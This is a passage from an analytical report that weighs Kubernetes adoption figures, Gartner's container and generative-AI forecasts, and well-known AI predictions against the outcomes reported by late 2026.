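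Docker kept its tools for programmers and raised $35 million from existing investors to develop them. In 2021 it began charging larger companies for its desktop program, and by 2022 it had recovered enough for investors to value it at about $2.1 billion. But its business running containers for large companies was gone, even though more companies were using containers every year. An investor in 2015 could have correctly predicted that containers would spread and still lost money by expecting Docker to control the market.

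### How many companies use Kubernetes?

The most widely quoted adoption figure comes from CNCF (2026), which announced in January that 82 percent of container users ran Kubernetes in production, meaning for real work, and called this "near-universal adoption". The figure excludes companies that don't use containers.

Cloud Native Now's *CNCF Survey Surfaces Widespread Adoption of Kubernetes Clusters* soon reported the same 82 percent as a share of all 628 IT professionals surveyed, rather than of only those who worked with containers. If, say, 560 of the 628 worked with containers, 82 percent would be about 459 people, or 73 percent of all respondents.

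The larger problem is that 98 percent of respondents already used some kind of cloud-native technology, the CNCF's term for containers and related tools. Such a survey can show which of these tools users prefer, but not how many companies use them. Even in this group, only 25 percent used cloud-native technology for all their software development and deployment, and another 34 percent for most of it.

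Gartner, which is independent of the CNCF, gives a much lower starting point. Its report *A CTO's Guide to Navigating the Cloud-Native Container Ecosystem* (Chandrasekaran and Katsurashima, 2023) puts the share of organisations running containers in production at under 50 percent in 2023. If 45 percent of organisations did so, and 82 percent of those used Kubernetes, about 37 percent of all organisations would be using it. Gartner's figure and the 82 percent come from different years and samples, so this calculation only illustrates how much the denominator matters.

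Counting organisations also gives a bank with one small container the same weight as a company that runs everything in containers. The Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran wrote in *These are the top 5 enterprise questions on containers and Kubernetes* (SiliconANGLE, 2020) that close to a third of the enterprises in a conference poll had containers in production. Yet Gartner estimated that less than 5 percent of enterprise applications ran in them.

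This gap helps explain Hightower's guess that under 1 percent of people were running containers when it felt as though everyone was. He told The Stack that companies still had more Windows servers than containers. Many companies could truthfully say they had adopted containers while running nearly all their software as before.

The research firm SlashData surveyed more than 12,500 developers and estimated that there are 19.9 million cloud-native developers worldwide, a figure CNCF (2026) announced in March. SlashData published the report with the CNCF, so it is not fully independent. The estimate is also hard to convert into a number of Kubernetes users, because many companies now give their programmers an internal platform that hides Kubernetes, so some people use it every day without dealing with it directly.

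### Gartner's forecasts

In June 2020, Michael Warrilow of Gartner said there had been "considerable hype" about containers but fewer production deployments. In the same announcement, Gartner (2020) predicted that more than 75 percent of organisations would be running containers in production by 2022, up from under 30 percent. Gartner later reported that fewer than half were doing so in 2023.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
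|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75 percent of organisations run containers in production | June 2020 | 2022 | Missed; under 50 percent in 2023 |
| 70 percent run more than two containerised applications | 2021 or earlier | 2023 | Missed, unless trials count |
| Up to 15 percent of enterprise applications run in containers | June 2020 | 2024 | No comparable later figure |
| Container management revenue reaches $944 million | June 2020 | 2024 | Exceeded; $2.5 billion, perhaps on a wider definition |
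| Over 85 percent of organisations run containers in production | October 2020 | 2025 | No comparable later figure |
| Over 95 percent do so | March 2023 | 2028 | Not yet due |

The 70 percent forecast appears in an article by TDWI (2021), a training and research company. The date of the 2025 forecast has passed, but checking it would take a new count on the same basis. For it to come true, the share would have had to rise by more than 35 percentage points in two years, after rising much more slowly before then. Gartner has also kept moving its target to later years. A summary on Bitpipe, a site that distributes business reports, gives another version of the forecast, with over 90 percent by 2027.

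Gartner was right that more companies would use containers, but it overestimated how quickly they would move. In the same announcement, Warrilow had said the likely obstacle was the time companies need to rewrite or replace old applications. A bank can install Kubernetes in a few weeks and then spend years moving its programs onto it. "Up to 15 percent" is a more cautious forecast, but it is hard to prove wrong because a result of 6 percent would also fit it.

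Gartner seems to have been too pessimistic about revenue. The container management market reached $2.5 billion in 2024, according to Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025). Reaching that figure from $466 million in 2020 would require average growth of about 52 percent a year, but AWS says the market grew by just over 20 percent in the latest year. Growth may have slowed sharply, or Gartner may now count products that it left out in 2020. Either way, slower adoption is compatible with higher revenue, since the companies that did adopt containers may have used far more of them than Gartner expected.

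### Idle servers

One benefit Chandrasekaran listed in 2020 was efficient use of resources, but Cast AI's *Kubernetes optimization report* (2026) suggests that many companies aren't getting it. Cast AI measured tens of thousands of clusters (groups of machines that Kubernetes manages together) on the three largest clouds. In 2025 the clusters used an average of 8 percent of their processor capacity, down from 10 percent the year before, and 20 percent of their memory, down from 23 percent.

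The scheduler reserves what engineers ask for, which may be much more than their programs use. Suppose a server has eight processor cores and runs four programs. Each team reserves two cores because its program once needed nearly that much on a busy day. On an average day each program uses 0.16 of a core, so together they use 8 percent of the server. The scheduler still treats the server as full, so the company rents another for a fifth program.

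Cast AI says teams rarely lower their requests, partly because they don't see the bill. They also copy the same settings into new projects. But padded requests explain only part of the waste. Cast AI also found that companies paid for much more capacity than their programs had reserved, and that the gap was growing.

Cast AI sells software that adjusts these requests automatically, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Its data also come from organisations that later switched on its software, which companies with a lot of waste have more reason to do. The true average for all Kubernetes users may therefore be higher than 8 percent.

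Unused capacity can also be useful. A shop that needs 100 servers for one week in November may sensibly keep some spare capacity in October, especially if a crash would cost it more than the servers. Cast AI, which sells software that reallocates memory, disputes that reserving extra capacity makes programs more reliable. It gives a single example, which it chose itself, of a cluster where programs kept running out of memory and crashing despite generous reservations. The crashes almost stopped once Cast AI's software moved memory to the programs that needed it.

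The report doesn't compare these companies with similar ones that don't use Kubernetes, so it can't show whether Kubernetes made them more wasteful. It does show that installing Kubernetes isn't enough to match the efficiency Google had with Borg. Google had plenty of jobs that could wait, and it ran them on spare capacity. A company with six websites and no such jobs has much less to run on its spare capacity.

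### Why 37signals and Gitpod left

37signals, which makes the project-management software Basecamp, moved several older applications from its own data centres to Amazon's cloud, then to Kubernetes on Google's. After network outages there, it made what it calls "a quick retreat" to Amazon's Kubernetes service. *De-cloud and de-k8s* (2023), by the company's operations team, explains that 37signals was leaving both Kubernetes and the cloud because, in many places, it had been putting in more money and effort than it got back.

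37signals' smallest application, a to-do list called Tadalist, shows what Kubernetes can add to a simple program. On Kubernetes, it ran as three copies, each with its own web server, plus a separate container for collecting logs. It also needed tools to add machines, direct traffic, connect storage, update internet addresses and cope with machines shutting down. After leaving Kubernetes, it ran on two application servers and two database servers behind a load balancer, which distributes visitors' requests. 37signals called this "a pretty standard" arrangement and said most of its applications needed nothing more.

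37signals kept its containers. It first planned to run Kubernetes on its own hardware, but found this very expensive and complicated. It then wrote a simpler tool, now called Kamal, that carries out an engineer's commands one after another. The company's *Leaning imperative* defends this approach as more direct than describing a desired state and leaving software to bring it about. The time needed to install a new version of a program fell from several minutes to about one.

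37signals has also advertised large savings, which an article listed on Basecamp's *Cloud exit* page puts at more than $10 million over five years. These savings come from buying servers instead of renting them, so they are little evidence of what Kubernetes costs, since a company can run it on its own servers too. According to 37signals' *The big cloud exit FAQ*, the same people ran the applications before and after the move, so it didn't reduce the payroll.

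Gitpod, which provides programmers with ready-made workspaces in the cloud, had a very different problem. It announced in October 2024 that it was leaving Kubernetes after six years, although with 1.5 million users it should have been well placed to benefit. Gitpod explained in *We are leaving Kubernetes* that its workspaces behaved unlike ordinary applications. A workspace may do almost nothing for an hour and then suddenly need a lot of processing power. If other workspaces on the same machine are using that power, the programmer notices the delay immediately.

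Security was harder still. Programmers want to install whatever they like in their workspaces, but giving them full control of a container could put the whole machine at risk. Gitpod built complicated workarounds and had to keep adapting them as Kubernetes changed. Customers who ran Gitpod on their own Kubernetes systems often underestimated how hard that would be and needed a lot of support from Gitpod.

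Gitpod still called Kubernetes "a fine choice" for ordinary applications, and the system it built to replace Kubernetes kept control loops that work towards a desired state. Gitpod was also launching that system as a new product, so it had a reason to stress Kubernetes's faults. 37signals gives Kamal away, but it too has made its departure part of its public image.

These cases show that Kubernetes can be more than a simple system needs and a poor fit for an unusual one, but not how often either happens. A company that leaves Kubernetes after a struggle may write a popular article about it, while one that pays for a cluster it doesn't need has little reason to tell anyone.

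### Managed services, hiring and AI

Managed services address some of these complaints. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others run the central controllers and the scheduler for their customers, so a company no longer has to run all of Kubernetes itself. Chandrasekaran wrote in 2020 that these services offer "operational simplicity", while the plain open-source version is easier to customise but complex to run. But 37signals was using managed services when it decided to leave, and it was still responsible for the extra tools around Tadalist. Gitpod said that managed services ease some of the difficulties but add restrictions of their own.

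A common standard also makes hiring easier. A company that uses Kubernetes can look for engineers who already know it, and doesn't risk losing the only person who understands a home-made system. Employers benefit from this even if some engineers chose Kubernetes partly to improve their job prospects. SlashData's estimate of 19.9 million cloud-native developers suggests a large pool, though many of them may know how to write programs for Kubernetes but not how to run it.

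The newest argument for Kubernetes is that companies need it to run AI models. A popular model has to run in many copies on expensive machines while demand rises and falls, which is close to the problem Google originally had. OpenAI said in 2021 it had expanded a Kubernetes cluster to 7,500 machines for work on models such as GPT-3. SlashData now counts 7.3 million AI developers as cloud-native, more than a third of its total.

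The CNCF calls Kubernetes the de facto "operating system" for AI. The 82 percent figure it cites in support covers all container users, so it doesn't measure AI use. Gartner's forecasts are more specific, but not yet due. *Google is a Leader in the 2025 Gartner Magic Quadrant* (Bartoletti, 2025) quotes its forecast that more than 75 percent of AI deployments will use containers by 2027. *Best container management platforms ranked for 2025* (TechTarget, 2025) quotes another, that 95 percent will use Kubernetes by 2028.

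Running AI on Kubernetes doesn't make it efficient. Cast AI found that clusters used an average of 5 percent of the capacity of their GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. An idle GPU costs dollars an hour, compared with cents for an idle processor core. Companies keep idle GPUs because they fear they won't be able to get them back, and they would fear this whatever software they used.

Some companies do better. One customer in Cast AI's report kept a cluster of 136 high-end GPUs 49 percent busy. Another, the education company ALLEN Digital, moved seven AI models from Amazon's specialised machine-learning service to Kubernetes, where several models could take turns on the same GPU. Cast AI, which supplied the software, says the move cut ALLEN Digital's costs by more than 70 percent.

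AI has given large operators another good reason to use Kubernetes, but most small companies can use AI without it. A company that sends its questions to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models over the internet doesn't need its own GPUs or cluster.

### When does Kubernetes pay for itself?

If Kubernetes costs a company F dollars a year to run and saves it s dollars for each server, the company breaks even when it has

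n = F / s

servers. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

A company rents servers for $5,000 each a year. Kubernetes would let its programs share machines, so it would need 30 percent fewer and save $1,500 a year for every server it has now. Automatic restarts and updates would save another $500 of engineers' time per server, for a total of $2,000. If the company ran Kubernetes itself, it would spend $300,000 a year on specialists, training and extra tools, so it would break even if it now has 150 servers.

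| Invented case | Yearly cost | Saving per server | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company runs Kubernetes itself | $300,000 | $2,000 | 150 servers |
| It uses a managed service | $120,000 | $2,000 | 60 servers |
| It uses a managed service and saves $40,000 on hiring and training | $80,000 | $2,000 | 40 servers |
| It uses a managed service, but padded requests mean it needs as many servers as before | $120,000 | $500 | 240 servers |

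With ten servers and a managed service, the company would save $20,000 a year and spend $120,000. To break even, it would need another $100,000 a year in benefits, perhaps from fewer outages. With 1,000 servers, the company would be $1.7 million better off if it ran Kubernetes itself, though in practice the yearly cost would grow with the system.

Padded resource requests matter as much as the choice of a managed service. They raise the break-even point from 60 servers to 240, so a company with 100 would go from saving $80,000 a year to losing $70,000. A company that adopts Kubernetes to save money therefore has to keep checking how much its programs actually use.

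The largest expense of running Kubernetes is engineers' time, which is also the hardest to measure. 37signals kept the same operations team, so dropping Kubernetes freed some of its engineers' time without cutting their salaries. That time is worth something only if they have other useful work to do. Learning Kubernetes early can be sensible for a young company that expects to grow from ten servers to 500, but most young companies never get that big, and one that does can usually afford to switch later, especially if its programs are already in containers.

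### The verdict on the four measures

| Measure | Kubernetes |
|---|---|
| Use | The standard choice among companies with many containers; much less common among companies in general |
| Value to the user | High for large systems with changing demand; often too low to cover the cost for small, steady ones |
| Money invested against money earned | A growing market worth $2.5 billion in 2024, but no reliable total for what suppliers invested; Docker sold its enterprise business |
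| Forecasts against outcomes | Adoption forecast for 2022 missed; revenue forecast for 2024 apparently exceeded |

Kubernetes was oversold in the strict sense that adoption fell well short of Gartner's main forecast. This miss was much less serious than those for enterprise blockchains, because companies kept adopting containers after the deadline. If Gartner's forecasts had allowed a few more years, some might look quite good.

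The revenue Kubernetes generates is hard to measure because the software is free. Gartner expected from the start that direct revenue would be only a small part of what containers brought in, since cloud companies also earn money from the machines that containers run on. They would earn some of that money without Kubernetes, so it is hard to tell how much Kubernetes added.

Kubernetes does a difficult job in large systems that somebody would otherwise have to do by hand or with home-made software, so the Red Hat engineer who called it one more wave of nonsense is wrong about those systems. The complaint is fairer for a business with a handful of servers and steady demand, which could have run its programs in containers without Kubernetes, as 37signals did. Nobody seems to have counted how many such businesses adopted it anyway.

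## Which early claims about generative AI have held up?

Enthusiasts' forecasts for generative AI, like Gartner's for containers, were often right about the direction of change but predicted it too soon. Sceptics who thought the technology had stopped improving did worse. Both camps' largest economic forecasts run into the 2030s, so nobody can yet say who was right about jobs and growth.

### How much code does AI write?

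Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made one of the few forecasts with a near deadline. On 10 March 2025, he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months (transcript published as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). In twelve months, he said, AI might be writing "essentially all of the code".

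Amodei did not say whose code he meant. The most natural interpretation is software in general, and the most charitable is code written at Anthropic. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, disagreed with him that same week. Krishna's own estimate was "more like 20-30%", and he gave no deadline (Fortune, 2025).

The six-month deadline passed in September 2025, and ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged that the forecast had not come true. Amodei disagreed. In an interview with Salesforce head Marc Benioff, he called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then conceded that it held on many teams but "not uniformly".

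*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, checked Amodei's forecast that AIs would be writing 90 percent of code by then. It put the AI share at about half of Anthropic's merged code, meaning code that programmers had added to a shared code base. A minority of teams were near 90 percent. Counting every single-use script might bring the whole company close to 90 percent, but few people would understand the forecast that way. Amodei therefore missed the deadline even on a favorable reading that counts only Anthropic's code.

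The miss was fairly small, though. Redwood Research took the forecast to mean a 65 percent chance of success within six months, which leaves 35 percent for what happened. A rival forecaster who had put 75 percent on a miss would have beaten Amodei by

log₂(0.75 / 0.35) ≈ 1.1 bits,

where one bit means giving the actual outcome twice the probability. One result of that size says little about how good a forecaster is.

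By the twelve-month deadline in March 2026, how far Amodei's forecast had come true depended heavily on the company. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, said in January that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). A lower figure for February, 70 to 90 percent, appeared in techyes' *Google says 75 percent of all its new code is AI-generated*. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that Google's share rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 50 percent in autumn 2025 and 75 percent in spring 2026. The technology blog Daring Fireball had saved the forecast for a year, expecting to mock it, but its *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei had been wrong mainly in oversimplifying.

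Most companies were far below these figures. DX, a firm that measures programmers' productivity, asked developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code AI had written. The average for the first quarter of 2026 was about 30 percent, much the same as in the previous quarter. The figure is rough because developers estimated from memory, but it is at the top of Krishna's range. That range was about right for an ordinary company a year later, but far too low for Google.

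*A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined changes to 5,682 open-source code repositories that much other software depends on. The share of changes declared to have involved AI rose from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026. These figures are a minimum for AI use, because many programmers use AI without saying so, and some of the elevenfold rise may come from programmers becoming more open about it.

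A high share of AI-written code doesn't mean an equally large gain in output. A team that used to write 1,000 lines a week by hand might produce 5,000 with AI: 500 by hand, 500 that AI wrote in place of the programmers, and 4,000 lines of extra tests and internal charts that weren't worth writing before. AI has then written 90 percent of the code, but the team has done the same amount of core work. Redwood Research guessed that a 90 percent share at Anthropic would make engineers less than twice as productive. A commenter on its post expected them to be at least four times as productive, arguing that good companies check code before merging it.

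Two related forecasts cannot be judged yet. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in spring 2025 that AI would generate 95 percent of code within five years, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Amodei also told the Council on Foreign Relations that in two to four years, models would be "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across a whole bunch of fields" and able to do any remote work that people do. He put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent. The period he gave runs from March 2027 to March 2029.

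Amodei has since told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress went roughly as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That margin may be fair for a ten-year trend, but it would excuse almost any error in a six-month forecast.

### Did AI agents join the workforce in 2025?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his January 2025 blog post *Reflections* that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" by the end of that year.

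AI agents did start doing paid programming work in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both sold coding agents that year, and Anthropic's Boris Cherny wrote in January 2026 that he had submitted 22 changes to the company's code in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. Outside programming, the agents of 2025 still performed poorly. The best one tested that October completed only 2.5 percent of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard.

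Altman's claim about companies' output did not come true on time, except perhaps at a few technology firms. Even in October 2026, Gartner found that only 17 percent of organisations had deployed AI agents. Because Altman said "may", his forecast can't strictly fail, but readers took it as a prediction, and OpenAI benefited from that.

### Goldman Sachs and Daron Acemoglu on growth

The investment bank Goldman Sachs published the most quoted economic forecast in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023), the bank estimated that 300 million jobs worldwide "could be exposed to automation" and that AI would "eventually" raise yearly world GDP by 7 percent. *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7%* (Goodpaster, 2023), a repost of the bank's own summary, adds that productivity growth could rise by 1.5 percentage points over ten years.

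Goldman estimated that 300 million jobs were exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do some of their tasks. People often repeat this as a forecast of 300 million lost jobs, but Goldman expected most exposed workers to keep their jobs and use AI for part of the work. It also pointed out that new occupations had historically made up for the ones that automation removed. Its estimate describes what AI could do and gives no date by which it could be tested.

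The growth forecast is easier to test, but not yet. Ten years from March 2023 ends in 2033, and "eventually" could mean later still.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, made the best-known low estimate that year in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He expected "no more than a 0.66% increase" in total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. His sum is short enough to check by hand:

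1. AI can affect about 20 percent of the tasks in the American economy.
2. Companies will find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of those within ten years, which makes 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. On those tasks, AI will cut total costs by about 14.4 percent.
4. The gain for the whole economy is the share of tasks times the saving: 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 percent.

Acemoglu then lowered the figure to about 0.53 percent, because the early experiments had tested AI on tasks that were easy to learn. Under his method, if the saving per task stayed the same, companies would have to use AI profitably for almost half of all tasks to raise productivity by 7 percent (0.07 / 0.144 ≈ 49 percent).

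Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by 0.66 percent over ten years is still unresolved. He relied on experiments from 2022 and 2023, and AI can now do far more than the systems they tested, so he probably underestimated what it can affect. His final figure is not necessarily too low, because it also depends on how quickly companies reorganise their work, and they may be slow. The estimate comes to less than 0.07 percent a year, which is smaller than the usual revisions to official productivity statistics. After two and a half years, economists could not reliably detect a gain that small or rule it out.

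### Announcements that it was over

*Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, a 2024 essay by Widder and Hicks for Harvard's Ash Center, described the bubble as "now slowly deflating". This was partly right. Corporate buyers were becoming less impressed, and by early the next year Gartner (2025) reported that expectations of generative AI's capabilities were falling because so many first trials had failed. But investment and public attention kept growing, which doesn't fit the description of a deflating bubble. Much of the essay is about damage that would outlast the hype, including carbon emissions and a web full of unreliable text, and that argument doesn't depend on when the bubble deflates.

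OpenAI had just released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users found it disappointing after two years of build-up. Michael Hiltzik, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, called it "a bust" and wrote that the belief in AI's relentless march had come "to a screeching halt". His column ran under a headline about saying farewell to the AI bubble and preparing for the crash.

GPT-5 disappointed people, but it was roughly on the existing trend, and later models continued that trend. OpenAI had released several improved models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the last step looked small to anyone who had been using them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that GPT-5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, up from about one hour for the best model in March. The crash Hiltzik warned of had not arrived by December 2026, but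 he gave no date for it, so it could still happen.

Earlier claims that progress was stalling had proved wrong about the technology as a whole, though they may have been right about particular methods. The psychologist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. He can reply that he was criticising one approach, and that today's systems combine it with others. In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were struggling to build more advanced models. The report had some basis, because making models larger and training them on more text was bringing smaller gains than before. But the companies could also improve models by training them to reason at length before answering, and OpenAI had released its first such model, o1-preview, that September.

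The record so far looks like this.

| Claim | Made | Due | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs: 300 million jobs "could be exposed to automation" | March 2023 | No date | Can't be scored as a forecast of job losses |
| Goldman Sachs: AI will "eventually" add 7 percent to world GDP | March 2023 | 2033 at the earliest | Open |
| Acemoglu: "no more than a 0.66% increase" in total factor productivity | 2024 | 2034 | Open |
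| Widder and Hicks: the hype bubble is "now slowly deflating" | 2024 | Described the present | Right about corporate buyers, wrong about investment and attention |
| Altman: agents may "join the workforce" | January 2025 | End of 2025 | True in programming |
| Altman: they may "materially change the output of companies" | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed outside a few technology firms |
| Amodei: AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed, even at Anthropic |
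| Amodei: it may be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2025 | March 2026 | Close at Anthropic, missed for software in general |
| Krishna: "more like 20-30%" | March 2025 | No date | About right for an average company in early 2026, too low for AI companies |
| Amodei: models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners" in many fields | March 2025 | March 2027 to March 2029 | Open |
| Scott: AI generates 95 percent of code | Spring 2025 | Spring 2030 | Open |
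| Hiltzik: belief in AI's march came "to a screeching halt" | August 2025 | Described the present | Wrong about progress; the crash has no date |

### Where Gartner put generative AI

Gartner (2023) placed generative AI at the peak of inflated expectations that August and projected that it would bring "transformational benefit within two to five years". The projection can't be fully judged until August 2028, when the five years end.

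Two years later, generative AI was in the trough. BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025) reports Gartner's reasons. The average company had spent about $1.9 million on generative AI in 2024, yet fewer than 30 percent of the managers in charge of AI thought their chief executives were satisfied with the results. Only 43 percent of organisations said their data was ready for AI, and fewer than half had formal policies on who could use it and how. These are mostly problems with the companies buying the technology. Gartner (2025) announced that August that AI agents were at the peak.

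In 2026 the picture became harder to read, because Gartner placed different parts of the technology separately.

| Date | What Gartner placed | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Generative AI | Peak |
| August 2025 | Generative AI | Trough |
| January 2026 | AI as a whole | Trough "throughout 2026" |
| May 2026 | Generative AI applications, such as coding assistants | Slope |
| July 2026 | Chatbots and other generative AI applications | Due on the plateau "soon" |

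The January placing comes from a Gartner (2026) announcement about spending. A week earlier, Gartner's webinar *IT Spending Forecast 4Q25* (2026) had described generative AI as only now "entering" the trough, five months after Gartner's chart put it there. By May, some applications had moved past the trough, according to Hwang, a reporter at the South Korean site Digital Today, who cited The Register's account of a Gartner chart of 30 generative AI technologies. Coding assistants and video generators were among those on the slope of enlightenment, but no technology had reached the plateau. In July, Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) called large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, the most mature technology on the chart. Gartner's October summary of its wider AI chart gives no single position for generative AI.

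Promoters and critics can therefore both cite Gartner accurately, since it shows generative AI recovering but had AI in the trough for all of 2026. The May chart also revives an old ambiguity about what qualifies a technology for the plateau. According to Hwang, more than half of the target market had already adopted the technology in these applications. Linden and Fenn associated the plateau with about 30 percent adoption, so by their figure the applications should already be there. Gartner evidently wants proof of benefits as well as adoption.

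Gartner's analysts place technologies on the curve by judgement and seldom move one backwards, so the sequence from peak to trough to slope can't confirm that the market followed the curve. If chatbots reach the plateau in 2027, they will have taken between four and five years, a little longer than Linden and Fenn allowed for fast technologies.

Gartner (2024) predicted that companies would abandon 30 percent of generative AI projects after a trial by the end of 2025. That date has passed, but companies rarely announce the trials they give up on, so the forecast is hard to score. Gartner also predicted that more than 40 percent of AI agent projects will be cancelled by the end of 2027, and that at least half of generative AI projects will go over budget through 2028. It is too early to judge either forecast.

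### What AI learned to do during the trough

Generative AI models improved faster than before while Gartner had the technology in the trough of its hype cycle. As early as March 2025, Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock called it a "paradox" that expectations were falling while AI companies spent billions on better models, and he expected this to last through 2026.

METR's measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is how long a skilled person needs, which may be very different from how long the AI takes. METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success is

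p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

The best model METR tested in March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take skilled people an hour. That isn't reliable enough to safely hand over an hour's work. The model succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes. If its success rate follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, it would complete about 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

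In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Because the tasks changed, the 27-hour figure can't be compared directly with the earlier one-hour figure, but horizons have clearly grown. Software work with checkable answers is also the work that suits AI best. METR found improvement on tasks that are harder to score too, though the amount is harder to measure.

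The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals about 29 hours each on average. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

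Even the best model therefore fell short on nearly six projects in ten. The index also excludes work that requires talking to the client during a project or being part of a team, which are large parts of most jobs. But a buyer who wrote off the technology after finding an agent useless in autumn 2025 would have been relying on a badly outdated result a year later.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can learn something unfamiliar. It puts a model in small game-like worlds without instructions, where it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every world and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on that setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The gap of almost 30 points between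 Astra's two scores shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model. A high score doesn't prove that a model can learn an unfamiliar job.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are a different kind of evidence. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little space is needed to turn a needle in all directions. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. A day after finding the proof, OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

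In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers on which much of computing depends. The school method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true limit to be 2, but the proof shows that it is exactly 9/4. For n = 1,000, that reduces a billion steps to about 5.6 million, although the formula ignores constant factors that can make such methods impractical on real computers. The Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers from 1859, was also proved with AI that month.

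A mathematical proof is harder to exaggerate than almost anything else a technology company announces, because it is either correct or it isn't. The proofs AI models have produced show that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know. We can't work out a success rate from them, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones they fail on.

This is consistent with Gartner's description of the trough, in which surviving suppliers keep improving their products, but it contradicts the common use of "trough" to mean that a technology has stalled. By October 2026 Gartner was reporting that companies' concerns had moved from what the models could do to whether applications were reliable and worth the money. Advances in what models can do, such as a proof about prime numbers, don't show whether an application is worth the money to an accounts department.

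### Why these forecasts are a poor sample

The table lists claims that became widely known, usually because they were bold or came from someone famous. Careful forecasts get less attention, so a list like this can mislead readers about how often forecasters are right.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 forecasts about AI, 900 are moderate and 60 percent of them come true, while 100 are extreme and 20 percent of them come true, so 56 percent are right overall. If the press remembers 50 of the extreme forecasts and 20 of the moderate ones, regardless of outcome, only about 31 percent of the remembered forecasts are right, although nobody has misreported anything. If reporters instead preferred forecasts that had come true, the remembered ones would overstate how accurate the full set was.

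The claims are also not independent. Altman and Amodei run competing companies with similar technology and similar reasons for optimism, and two of the forecasts about code come from the same few minutes of one talk. The twelve claims in the table therefore amount to much less than twelve separate tests. They can show that particular people were wrong about particular dates, but not how often enthusiasts or sceptics are right.

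Redwood Research worried that its post would discourage specific predictions, and promised to make a point of praising the heads of AI companies if they made meaningful short-term ones. It asked for more forecasts covering the next three to twelve months, with clear rules for deciding whether they came true. Anthropic could have avoided most of the argument about the 90 percent figure by stating in advance whose code counted and how it would measure the share.

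## Do people and companies get value from generative AI?

Far more people use generative AI than ever used blockchains or Kubernetes, and most workers who use it say it saves them time. Companies have seen much less benefit. In a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, *Firm Data on AI*, 2026). Both findings can be true, because AI still helps with only a small part of most people's work, and an hour saved doesn't necessarily become an hour of extra output.

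### How many people use it?

OpenAI said at the end of September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October 2026 that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The totals aren't comparable, because a monthly count includes people who don't use the app every week. Many people also use both ChatGPT and Gemini.

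The share of American employees who had used generative AI at work in the past week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. These figures come from a representative online survey of adults under 65, reported in *Does generative AI save time at work?* on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog.

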